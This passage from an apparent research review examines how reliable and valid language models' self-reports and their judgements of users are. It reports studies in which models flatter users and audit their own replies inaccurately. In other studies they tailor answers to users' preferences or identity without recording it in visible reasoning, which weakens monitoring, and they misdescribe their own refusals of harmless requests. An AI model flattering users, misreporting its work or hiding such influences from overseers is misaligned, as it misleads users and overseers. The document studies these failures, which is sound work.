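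This doesn't replicate the earlier finding, since a model that can fake a good impression on request may not do so unprompted. It does show how much the format matters. In a "warm or cold" question, one option is much more desirable than the other. A researcher could instead ask whether a user seems more warm or more competent, which gives a flattering model no obvious choice. But a single answer can't show that the model considers the user neither. Okada and colleagues deal with a similar problem by combining many comparisons in a statistical model that estimates each trait separately.

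Psychologists sometimes reduce the pressure to be nice by asking how other people would see someone. Deas and McKeown used this method with their human annotators, telling them to judge how others would view each message, but did not give the models the same instruction. A user could ask a model "How would most people see me?" The question would still be about the user, but the model could present an unflattering answer as other people's opinion.

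### The two-process theory

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how post-training shapes what models say about themselves. It proposes two processes. In persona installation, a model learns to describe itself as warm, absorbed in things and purposeful. In attribution gating, it learns not to attribute distress, loss of control or dubious ambitions to itself, although it can still attribute them to other people.

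The researchers measure these processes with a questionnaire of 48 statements. Half describe a pleasant inner life ("Even little things can make me happy") and form scale B. The other half describe distress, faults or risky attitudes ("I tend to be lazy") and form scale A. A model rates its agreement with each statement in a separate conversation, and the researchers convert the ratings to scores between 0 and 1.

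The main test used 206 open-weight models from 11 organisations, including 67 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version. After post-training, the pleasant score rose in 62 of the pairs. The average change across all 67 was an increase of 0.20, and every organisation's average was positive. The distress score rose by only 0.04 on average, with large increases in some pairs and large decreases in others.

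The evidence for gating comes from having models answer the same questions both as themselves and as a typical human would. In an earlier test of 41 assistants, the quarter with the lowest distress scores averaged 0.19 on the distress statements when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a human. The quarter with the highest scores hardly changed, going from 0.54 to 0.58. So the low-scoring models can produce the unflattering answer but withhold it when it would be about them.

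Some of this difference exists before post-training. Base models also agree more with distress statements when playing a human, by an average of 0.09, which fits the idea that models learn part of the lean from human writing. Post-training can make the difference much larger. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 0.47 for distress as itself and slightly less as a human. After post-training, it scored 0.08 as itself and 0.37 higher as a human.

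Larger post-trained models tended to have lower distress scores (correlation of −0.42), while size made little difference among base models. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that developers may set stricter limits for their most capable models. They had not planned this analysis and say the result needs confirming on new models.

### How solid is the rise in warmth?

The comparison between base and post-trained models has the same weakness as Deas and McKeown's. Plisiecki and colleagues gave most post-trained models the questions as a chat, but gave base models plain text and allowed them to answer only with numbers on the scale. The 0.20 rise they found therefore combines the effects of post-training and format, as they acknowledge.

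The positive lean may also come from yes-saying, a general habit of agreeing with statements. Post-trained models agreed more with most kinds of distress statement and also with statements about staying calm, which is the pattern yes-saying would produce. Each scale has 20 statements for which agreement raises the score and four for which it lowers it, so yes-saying alone should have raised both scales by similar amounts. But the pleasant scale rose five times as much as the distress scale. This does not rule out yes-saying, because attribution gating could have lowered the distress score while yes-saying raised it.

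The standard prompt also begins by telling the model it is completing a psychometric questionnaire. Salecha and colleagues found that a similar statement made GPT-4's answers more flattering. Some of the warm self-description may therefore be test-taking behaviour that would not appear in ordinary conversation. Plisiecki and colleagues present their results as facts about how models describe themselves and make no claim about whether models have the experiences described.

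### From claims about itself to claims about the user

The theory concerns claims a model makes about itself. A model that calls itself happy won't necessarily call its users kind, so the theory explains Deas and McKeown's results only if persona installation also changes how the model describes other people. One statement on the pleasant scale, "I genuinely like the people I deal with", comes close to describing other people, but it is possible to like someone and still recognise that their message was rude.

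If persona installation does extend to users, the models whose pleasant scores rise most should also show the biggest increase in favourable answers about users. The existing data are too limited to test this. OLMo-2 7B's pleasant score doubled, from 0.37 to 0.75, but its base version already answered "warm" for 99.6 percent of users, so that share could hardly rise. Llama-3.1 8B's score rose less, from 0.40 to 0.56, while its "warm" answers doubled. Plisiecki and colleagues could not score the post-trained version of Llama-3.2 1B because it gave too few valid answers.

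Attribution gating is a closer parallel. By the estimates in the previous section, Llama-3.1 8B recognises about 77 percent of cold messages when asked about an unnamed author, but only about 7 percent when the user asks. As with the distress statements, the model can give the unflattering answer about one person but rarely gives it about another.

The parallel has two weak points. First, Plisiecki and colleagues found that gating depends on whether a statement claims an experience, and "you are cold" claims no experience for the model. The gate would have to cover a different kind of statement, one that might offend the listener. Second, if the parallel holds, post-training should widen the gap between answers about the user and answers about the author, but it barely did so for Llama-3.1 8B's judgements of warmth. The gap did widen in the five other comparisons between base and post-trained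 models, from at most 5 points to between 15 and 79, but those base models had hardly any gap because they gave nearly the same answer to everything.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Most of the explanations predict different results for simple changes to Deas and McKeown's experiment. For each explanation, the table shows how the share of favourable answers would be expected to change if that explanation alone were true.

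| Change to the experiment | Answer format | Politeness in training text | Sycophancy | Warm persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the answer words | Shrinks or reverses | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Say that a stranger wrote the message | Little change | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks less |
| Have the user say that they dislike flattery | Little change | Little change | Shrinks | Little change |
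| Give base and post-trained models the same transcript | Similar in both | Similar in both | Larger after post-training | Larger after post-training |

In the stranger test, the question should still come after the message. A stranger is better than the user's friend because a model that tends to please the user might flatter the friend too.

A model might answer "cold" more often just to satisfy a user who asked for bluntness, so the flattery test has to check which messages get the extra "cold" answers. If they go mainly to cold messages, the model could distinguish cold messages from warm ones and had been withholding negative answers. If they are spread evenly over warm and cold messages, the model is still answering to please the user.

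Separating sycophancy from a warm persona will probably take experiments on training itself. Finding both in the same model would not be enough to separate them, since one can cause the other. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in a 2026 *Nature* paper, cited in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), that training models to be warm can make them more sycophantic.

The OLMo models are useful because their developers publish versions from several stages of post-training. A model first learns to imitate example conversations, and later stages reward it for preferred or correct answers. Plisiecki and colleagues' pleasant score for OLMo-2 13B rises from 0.14 in the base model to 0.72 after the first stage, then slips to 0.65 by the end. The warm self-description therefore seems to come from imitation rather than rewards, although the switch to a chat format happens at the same point. Asking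 each version "What is your impression of me?" would show whether favourable answers about users arrive at the same stage. If the answers became more favourable only once the rewards began, sycophancy would be the better explanation. An earlier rise would be harder to interpret, because the example conversations could contain flattery.

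## Reliability, or how steady the answers are

Suppose a model rates one user's warmth at 7 out of 10 and another's at 5. The gap could come from a difference in how the model represents the two users. It could also be an accident of the wording, the order of the options or the random choice of the next word, in which case a second attempt might reverse it. Psychologists face the same problem with questionnaires and exams. They define the reliability of scores as the share of their variation that isn't accidental.

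### True scores and errors

Classical test theory, the usual starting point, treats every observed score X as a true score T plus an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average result of repeating the measurement endlessly, and the error is whatever a single attempt adds or takes away. If errors are unrelated to true scores, their variances add up (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), so:

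reliability = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

If a model's warmth ratings for a group of users have a true variance of 3 and an error variance of 1, their reliability is 0.75.

The term "true score" is misleading because the score includes any consistent bias. If a model adds two points to every user's warmth rating on every repetition, those points are part of the true score. Adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the variance, so a uniform positive bias has no effect on reliability.

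Nobody can observe the true score T directly, so researchers estimate reliability by measuring more than once. If two measurements share the same true scores and their errors are independent with equal variance, the correlation between them equals the reliability. The common estimates differ in what the researcher repeats.

| Estimate | With people | With a language model | Errors it can reveal |
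|---|---|---|---|
| Retest | Give the same test again later | Sample the answer again, or ask again months later | Random word choice, updates to the model |
| Parallel forms | Give a second version of the test | Reword the question or reorder the options | Wording and layout |
| Internal consistency | Ask several questions about one trait | Ask whether the user seems friendly, sincere, kind | Quirks of single questions |
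| Inter-rater | Use several judges | Use several models | Differences between judges |

The usual index of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For k questions:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

If the answers to the questions are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. If the answers rise and fall together, the total varies more. For example, the total for two perfectly correlated questions with a variance of 1 each has a variance of 4, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1.

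Agreement between judges is harder to interpret when the judges are models than when they are people. The four annotators who compared messages for Deas and McKeown agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and their disagreements look like ordinary errors about the messages. If a researcher uses several models to learn about a user, disagreement between the models is also error. But if the researcher wants to know each model's own impression, the models may disagree because their impressions differ.

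Different ways of estimating reliability can give very different results for the same model. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), researchers asked seven models for advice on decisions, describing the same probabilities as gains or as losses, and generated three answers to each prompt. The advice differed much more between the two descriptions than between repeats of the same one, so resampling alone would have made the advice seem steadier than it was.

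### Steady answers that carry no information

When users asked for its impression of them, Llama-3.2 1B answered "warm" every time. It would presumably give the same answers if asked again, but because the answers have no variance, their reliability is 0/0, which is undefined. The percentage of repeated answers is therefore a poor substitute for reliability. If a model answered "cold" to one message in a hundred, chosen at random on each run, and "warm" to the rest, two runs would agree on 98 percent of messages, but the reliability would be zero.

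Switching off randomness also makes a measure look more reliable than it is. At a temperature of zero, a model always writes the most probable word, so asking the identical question again should give the identical answer. That consistency comes from the setting, so it is not evidence that the measure is reliable. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, adds that the conditions with the highest reliability may be the least like how people normally use a model.

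Random sampling adds error to a model's answers, and averaging over the possible answers can reduce that error more than taking the most probable one. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight open models rate their own states from 0 to 9 during conversations, then compared three ways of reading the same 32,000 answers: the most probable digit, a randomly sampled digit, and the average of all ten digits weighted by their probabilities. For happiness ratings, the correlation with a probe reading taken as the model began its answer was 0.31 for the sampled digit, 0.35 for the most probable digit and 0.44 for the weighted average.

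The weighted average probably does better because it preserves small differences in probability that a single written answer hides. It could also help with questions about users. Llama-3.1 8B called nearly all users competent, but it may still have assigned "competent" a higher probability for brilliant users than for helpless ones.

Answers can also repeat well, vary sensibly and still be wrong. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and fill in a clinical questionnaire. In 30 percent of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 runs gave the same score. Yet the simulated patients scored higher than the published cases they were supposed to match.

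Reliability may not rise even when error really falls. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, cut the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of models' personality scores by roughly 15 to 33 percent. This made the answers steadier, but if the training also made the models more alike, the true variance fell too, and reliability could have risen or fallen.

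Deas and McKeown's "self-consistency" compares one answer with the trait behind the message. It is closer to a test of validity, or whether the answers measure what they are supposed to measure, than of reliability, which requires comparing repeated answers. A model that always called warm users cold and cold users warm would have perfect reliability and a self-consistency of 0 percent. Deas and McKeown call the first-person answers "unreliable" because they lean positive and match the traits badly, but this doesn't show whether the model would answer the same way twice.

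### What averaging can repair

A researcher can make a noisy measure more reliable by asking in several ways and averaging the answers, as Holmov and colleagues do. If *r* is the typical correlation between two wordings and *k* is the number of wordings, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Averaging five wordings that correlate at 0.40 gives a reliability of 5 × 0.40 / (1 + 4 × 0.40) = 2.0 / 2.6, or about 0.77. Ten would give 0.87 and twenty 0.93, so each extra wording helps less than the one before. Reliability rises because independent errors partly cancel out when one wording happens to push a user's score up and another pushes it down.

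Averaging the wordings does not remove an error they all share. If each wording adds two points to a user's warmth rating, so does the average, however reliable it is. Shared errors that differ between users are worse because they also inflate the reliability estimate. For example, if all five wordings produce higher warmth ratings for long messages, whatever the tone, the correlation between wordings rises and the formula includes the effect of length in the true variance. Five first-person questions that all come after the message and list "warm" first are therefore a weaker check than five that vary these features.

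Short questionnaires leave a lot of room for error. Pikuliak (2024), in *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, simulated 1,000 sets of random answers to the Political Compass, an online quiz with 19 economic and 43 cultural questions that other researchers had given to models. The margin of error around the score from a single set often covered all four political quadrants. Random answering could not be ruled out for most of the models in the original study.

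Plisiecki and colleagues show how much steadier results become when models are asked many questions. For each original statement, they calculated how much more models differed when answering as themselves than when playing a human. When they repeated the identical statements eight months later, the new figures correlated with the old ones at only 0.54, and those for paraphrased statements at 0.39. Scores averaged over 24 statements were far steadier, with alphas of 0.82 to 0.94 and an eight-month correlation of 0.93, though this doesn't establish whether the self-descriptions are valid.

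Unreliable measures also make relationships look weaker than they are. Psychologists call this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose a model's answers about users have a reliability of 0.50, a probe's readings have a reliability of 0.80, and the two would correlate at 0.60 without measurement error. A researcher would observe a correlation of 0.60 × √0.40, or about 0.38, and may conclude that the answers have little to do with the hidden state. Averaging the answers to five such questions would raise their reliability to 0.83 and the observed correlation to 0.49.

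The researcher could also recover the 0.60 by dividing 0.38 by √0.40. But this correction is only as accurate as the reliabilities used in it. Someone who ran the model at temperature zero, saw identical answers and entered a reliability of 1 for them would get 0.42 instead.

The formula also implies that a measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its own reliability. In Deas and McKeown's data, the hit and false-alarm rates estimated earlier imply a correlation of about 0.62 between Llama-3.1 8B's third-person answers about warmth and the traits behind the messages, so the reliability of those answers must be at least 0.62 squared, or just under 0.4. For the first-person answers, the correlation is about 0.18 and the minimum is 0.03, so their reliability could be almost anything. Averaging would help if the model gives its few "cold" answers to different users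 on each attempt, but not if it gives them to the same users every time. Running the experiment twice with fresh samples would distinguish these possibilities.

### Order, wording and context

The best-known source of error in multiple-choice answers is the layout of the options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They shuffled the answers among the option letters and calculated each model's "A-bias", the probability it gave to option A minus the probability expected by chance. All the models had a substantial bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Post-training did little to reduce it. Depending on the order of the options in the question about sex, GPT-2 could appear to represent a population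 with far too many women or far too few.

Averaging over every order of the options removes this error, but there may be little left to measure. The base models' averaged answers were close to an even split on every question, including questions that nearly all Americans answer the same way. Post-trained models' averaged answers differed more from question to question. These models are old, and Deas and McKeown's questions offered words without letter labels, so the size of the bias may not be the same in newer models or on those questions. Checking a question with two options only requires asking it twice, once in each order.

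The order of the questions also changes the answers, even without any randomness in how the model answers. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, 2026) gave models personality questionnaires in 250 random orders at temperature zero, with earlier questions and answers left in the conversation. Larger models were steadier, but even in models with over 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

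Whether 0.3 is a lot depends on the differences a researcher wants to detect. If true scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the reliability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09) = 0.80. If they have a standard deviation of 0.3, it is 0.50. Some of the larger models' steadiness may also be an artefact of their more extreme scores, because scores near the end of a scale, such as those from a model that calls everybody warm, have less room to move.

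Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. Paraphrasing the questions increased the variation in the four larger models' answers beyond what reordering produced, but had no clear effect on the rest. Letting models reason before they answered usually made their answers less consistent, even though the models tended to assign higher probabilities to the words they wrote. A model's confidence in a single answer is therefore a poor guide to whether it would give that answer again.

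The same problem affects questions about a model's own condition. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) adapted a psychological scale of wellbeing, with questions about autonomy, purpose in life, self-acceptance and similar matters. When they altered the prompts without changing the meaning, the models' answers generally changed. Some narrower patterns of consistency remained, so the changes weren't purely random, but Tagliabue and Dung were uncertain whether the scale measured welfare at all.

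More training does not necessarily make answers less sensitive to wording. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tracks how often OLMo denied being conscious under five framings of the question. Before any training, the denial rates differed by 0.4 percentage points. From the first billion tokens of training onward, they always differed by more than 30 points, and after four trillion tokens they differed by 43.2. The untrained network was the steadiest because its output had nothing to do with the question. When the prompt stated that the model had no inner life, the model denied consciousness 92 percent of the time.

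Other text in the context can also shift an answer, even when the question stays the same. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four frontier models of late 2025 an impossible task in which a validator rejected every submission. With each action, the model had to rate its distress from 1 to 7. Some runs included a useless tool that was described as clearing "processing strain". After using it, models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although nothing about the task had changed. A tool with a neutral description had much less effect, and none on Claude Opus 4.5. Two of the four models still lowered their ratings when explicitly told to ignore such language.

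Part of that drop may be due to the ratings' unreliability. The description told models to use the tool when they noticed strain, so they probably used it when their ratings were unusually high, and an unusually high rating tends to be followed by a lower one whatever happens in between. This can't fully explain the drop, because ratings over the whole session were also lower in runs with the soothing description than with the neutral tool.

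Szeider leaves open whether the description changed only the report or also some internal state that the report tracked. If only the report changed, the 1.17 points are a systematic error, and a retest with the same tool would repeat it. If the internal state changed too, they are part of the true score at that moment. We can't tell which happened from reliability statistics, because both would produce the same ratings.

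### Reliable among whom?

A reliability figure is specific to one population, because the true variance in the formula is the variance between members of that population. For prompted judgements, the members could be different models, different users or different moments in one conversation. Suppose the error variance of a warmth rating is always 1, and true ratings have a variance of 4 between models, 1 between users and 0.25 between moments. The same question then has a reliability of 0.80 for comparing models, 0.50 for comparing users and 0.20 for following one user through a conversation.

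The high reliability figures for Plisiecki and colleagues' questionnaire are for comparing models, and mean that a model that scores higher than another will probably keep its lead. They don't show that one model's answers can distinguish two users, since the questionnaire has no questions about users. The figures also depend on which models a researcher includes. In the later test of 206 models, alpha for the distress scale was 0.87 among post-trained models and 0.62 among base models.

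Measured reliability rises when the cases are very different from one another, even if the questions are no better. In *Stable Personas* (2026), researchers assigned models personas of high, moderate or low intensity and had them describe themselves. Only 5.5 percent of the variation in the self-reports lay between conversations. That is steady, but the researchers had built large differences into the personas, and the same amount of error would matter far more among personas that were nearly alike. Differences in how cases were chosen may partly explain conflicting results in personality research. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that models' scores varied widely across repeated measurements, while *From Prompts to Constructs* cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores stayed stable for about four months.

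What counts as error also depends on the population. In Martorell and Bianchi's conversations, models' average ratings of their own states rose by 0.30 to 0.86 points between the first turn and the tenth. A researcher following a conversation over time may want to measure that rise, but it is error for a researcher who compares users and collects ratings for some early in the conversation and for others late. Martorell and Bianchi also had the models rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive the user seemed at each turn, but they used only one wording for each trait, so we can't tell from their data how much of a rating depends on the wording.

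Testing how reliably a model distinguishes its users would require many users, one model and several versions of the question. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for testing models' personalities, could serve as a template. It varies the temperature, the instructions, the wording of the questions, and the wording and order of the options, with three versions of each, and keeps the earlier conversation in place. In a test of the model's impressions of its users, variance between users would count as true variance, and variance between versions as error. The messages should come from ordinary users, because messages written by "vicious" and "caring" characters would make the question look more reliable than it is in use.

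## Validity, or what a report about the user must match

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a measure as measuring what it is named for. If a model rated users who write long messages as warmer on every attempt, its ratings would be reliable, but they would measure length at least as much as warmth. Researchers usually test validity by comparing scores with a criterion, an independent standard for what the scores should be, such as melting ice for a thermometer. A model's answer about its user has at least five possible criteria, and the same answer can match one and contradict another.

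### Two accounts of validity

Most psychological traits have no known reference point for checking a test, as melting ice provides for a thermometer. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that such a trait gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations to other traits and to things people can observe. A theory of anxiety might predict that scores on an anxiety test rise before an exam and fall after a sedative. Correct predictions support both the test and the theory, but if a prediction fails, either could be wrong. For a model's answers about warmth, the network might predict that "warm" becomes more likely as a message gets friendlier, and that it doesn't depend on whether the message is about laptops or gardening.

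Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this idea into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). A researcher measures at least two traits with at least two methods and examines the correlations among all the measures. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait should agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different traits should agree less. The correlations below are invented examples for a model and a panel of people who rate the same users.

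| | Model, warmth | Model, competence | People, warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, competence | 0.80 | | |
| People, warmth | 0.35 | 0.30 | |
| People, competence | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The model's ratings correlate with the panel's at 0.35 for warmth and 0.30 for competence. But the model's warmth and competence ratings correlate with each other at 0.80, while the panel's do so at only 0.20. The model's two scores therefore mostly measure the same thing, perhaps general favourableness, and a researcher should not report them as separate impressions.

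In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that the network account confuses validity with the evidence for it. In their view, a test is a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Correlation is not enough for validity. For example, ice-cream sales correlate with drownings because both rise in hot weather, but they don't measure drownings, since reducing drownings with better lifeguards wouldn't change sales.

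The network and causal accounts can disagree about a language model because the user's message stays in the conversation. A rude message may lower the warmth that the model encodes. When the user later asks for the model's impression, the model may process the rude message again and answer "cold" on that basis. The answer would then correlate with the earlier impression because the message caused both, even though the impression did not affect the answer. That correlation would be evidence of the answer's validity on the network account, but on the causal account the answer would measure the rudeness of the message rather than the impression.

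The causal condition is stricter, but it is easier to test on a model than on a person because researchers can change a model's hidden state without changing the text. Holmov and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1 8B's hidden state into a much shorter list of numbers about the user and steered the model along directions in that list. Its multiple-choice answers about the targeted attribute changed 78 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for a random change of the same size.

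The causal account requires this kind of result, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers had trained the compressed version to reproduce these same answers, so it was likely to be good at changing them. Directions from the ordinary hidden state changed only 21 percent of them. Second, steering also changed the model's answers about the 12 untargeted attributes, 37 percent of the time on average. Either the model does not keep the attributes separate or the steering was imprecise, and either would weaken discriminant validity.

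### One answer, five criteria

Suppose a kind but exhausted user types "Still wrong. Do it properly this time." The model helps as patiently as it helps anyone, and a probe places the message low on warmth. The same message also appears in a test set, because a researcher asked for a message from a "rude" user. When asked for its impression of the user, the model answers "cold".

| Criterion | Reading for this message | Does "cold" match? | What a match would suggest |
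|---|---|---|---|
| The user's real traits | Warm | No | The model judges people accurately |
| The label behind an invented message | Cold | Yes | The model can recover the trait that a researcher requested |
| Human raters | Cold | Yes | The model judges text much as people do |
| A probe | Cold | Yes | The answer agrees with the hidden state |
| The model's later behaviour | Ordinary patient help | No | The answer predicts how the model treats the user |

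A user's real traits can't show whether a report matches the model's internal state, though they matter to anyone who wants to learn about the user, such as a company that builds customer profiles. A report can also be true by luck, so Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, judge a model's claims about a user by the evidence the user has given. If a user has said only that she is a software engineer who climbs and owns a cat, and the model writes that she lives in a modern flat, they count the claim as unsupported even if she does.

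A researcher can ask a model to invent messages from users with chosen traits and use those traits as labels, as Deas and McKeown did for hundreds of thousands of messages. Llama-3.1 8B's answers about warmth match these labels far better in the third person than in the first. But a label describes what the researcher requested, and the message may not fit it. When asked for a "fake" user, for example, the model wrote a polite time-traveller. A model could also score perfectly without having formed any impression of the user before the question, because it can work out the answer from the text when asked.

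Human raters avoid the problem of badly fitting labels because they judge the message itself, but they can share a model's prejudices. If both the raters and the model associate a dialect with incompetence, their agreement hides an error about the writer. Like labels, ratings are a standard for judging how a model reads text, and they don't directly measure its hidden state.

A probe is connected to the model's internal state, but it also needs validation. Martorell and Bianchi checked their probes for models' own states by steering along them. Another model, given pairs of replies, picked the one steered towards the intended state in 63 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model and the state. The replies therefore contained signs of the state that the probe was meant to measure. A probe trained on a model's answers would still be a weak criterion for those same answers, regardless of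 its effect when used for steering.

Auditors usually care about the model's later behaviour, since a harmless false impression may not need correcting. Behaviour is an indirect test of the report, because a model can encode an impression without acting on it, and many other things affect a reply. Some impressions do affect behaviour. Holmov and colleagues changed whether a model refused a harmful request by steering what it inferred about the user's intent, without changing the request's wording.

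The best evidence on whether a report reflects the model's internal state would therefore combine a validated probe with steering. Most published studies use the other criteria, which are easier to obtain.

### Claims about users, and audits of those claims

Sun and colleagues invented 150 users, each with a profile of 15 attributes, and gave 12 models only three facts about each user. The models then wrote dating profiles, described users' homes, chose birthday presents and did three similar tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted 143,616 claims from the replies into restated facts, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and fabrications. Stereotypes and fabrications count as over-inference, which made up 35 to 49 percent of each model's claims. A human annotator who did not see Claude's labels agreed with them about over-inference on 95 percent of 400 sampled claims.

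Each model also audited its own replies, listing its claims about the user and sorting them into the same four categories. Models that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it according to the judge, with a rank correlation of −0.60 between the two rates. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate, 13.0 percent, but the judge found 48.7 percent, the highest of any model. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 43.2 percent, and the judge found 35.1 percent, the lowest of any model.

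That correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 12 models, several of them related. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and Sun and colleagues call the result exploratory. It also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, two small models that reported very little over-inference. Without them, the rank correlation calculated from the published figures is only −0.33. It is safer to conclude that the audits did not identify the more careful models.

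Sun and colleagues suspect that some models apply the categories more strictly than others. The figures fit this explanation, since the rates in the audits span 45 percentage points and the judge's rates span only 14. A strict model reports many faults in its replies and a lenient one calls nearly everything reasonable, so the totals depend as much on how strict the model is as on the replies.

The standard should vary less within a single model than between models, and the audits were more useful for comparing replies from the same model. When the judge placed one reply above the model's median for over-inference and another below it, the model's own audit gave the worse reply the higher rate 58 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model, where chance would be 50 percent. Validity, like reliability, therefore depends on what a researcher wants to compare. An audit can help a developer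 decide which of a model's replies to doubt and still mislead a customer who is choosing between models.

Models were much more careful when asked directly what they could infer from the three facts. The judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of those inferences incorrect. These figures are not quite comparable with the over-inference rates, because an unsupported claim may be correct and some of the tasks encourage models to invent details. Over-inference reached 58 percent when the models described a home they knew nothing about, compared with 27 percent when they chose a present. Even so, a model that answers "What do you know about this user?" cautiously may not be as cautious when it writes on the user's behalf.

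### Adapting to users without mentioning it

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of what influenced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether that reasoning records a decision to tailor an answer to the user. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's preference. The evidence was either a short summary that stated the preference or emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer it. It came either in the user's message or through a tool, such as a search of the user's files.

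The researchers counted only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without this evidence. In these cases, the models' answers followed the user's preference 43 to 58 percent of the time, depending on how the evidence arrived. All 15 models were less likely to record the decision to tailor an answer when they had to infer the preference than when they could read it in a summary. They were also less likely to record it when the evidence came from a tool rather than the message. The share of preference-following answers with such a record was 77 percentage points lower with evidence from tools for OLMo 3.1 32B, and 8 points lower for GLM 5.2.

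Failure to understand the evidence is an unlikely explanation. In a separate task, the researchers showed 11 of the models the same material and asked which side the person favoured. Each model's answers matched the researchers' labels more than 80 percent of the time. These answers were quite accurate as third-person judgements of the user, but the reasoning was a much less complete record of how the preference influenced the reply.

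Some apparent omissions may not be real, because each disagreement had only two sides and an answer could match the user's side without being influenced by the user's preference. The rates also depend on which model judges the reasoning. A second judge model found a record of the decision more often in every model's reasoning, but the main differences remained.

Reading the reasoning also did little to help an outside observer. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna look for tailored answers, and it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 at ranking tailored cases above untailored ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Access to the reasoning raised that score by no more than 0.02.

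Holmov and colleagues cite a similar finding by Zhong and colleagues, that models adapt to the identity they infer for a user but rarely mention it. In the main experiments, the models had little to infer because the researchers supplied a name, an email address and a profession. The models had to connect these details to a person they had information about.

Of the 24 models compared, 22 expressed less confidence in their own future behaviour when the user was Amanda Askell than when the user was an ordinary person, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The reasoning mentioned the user's identity 64 percent of the time for GLM-4.6 and 30 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, but under 3 percent for the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, also recent, was at 63 percent. The effect on behaviour showed no matching decline. A researcher who used mentions in the reasoning to measure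 the user's influence would therefore have seen scores fall towards zero while the influence remained.

Both studies measure what models mention unprompted. Neither tested whether a model that had adapted its answer would, if asked, say that the user's identity or preference had played a part. A model might leave something out of its reasoning and still report it correctly when asked, so these results are evidence against treating the reasoning as a complete record, but only indirect evidence against self-reports.

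### What models say about their own behaviour

Researchers have tested self-reports against behaviour more often for models' own traits than for their impressions of users. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han and colleagues found that models gave coherent answers to human personality questionnaires, but that the resulting profiles did not predict the models' choices in behavioural tasks. One possible explanation is that the questionnaires cover traits that matter for people but mean little for a chatbot, such as being the life and soul of a party.

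Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, removed that explanation by writing 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He asked each of 25 models every question 30 times. Their answers grouped into five traits, with alphas of at least 0.93. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three judge models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

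| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts, engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses, is cautious) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers, offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

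The correlation between models' self-reports and people's ratings averaged 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 or more, so noise in them can't explain a figure this low. The self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, which people rated more reliably than any other trait. People and the judge models agreed about it, but the models' own descriptions had almost no relation to either set of ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

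The result for verbosity was better, but its interval (−0.18 to 0.70) is too wide to conclude much from. Models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably more words, so these self-descriptions may track whether a model adds things nobody requested more than how long its responses are.

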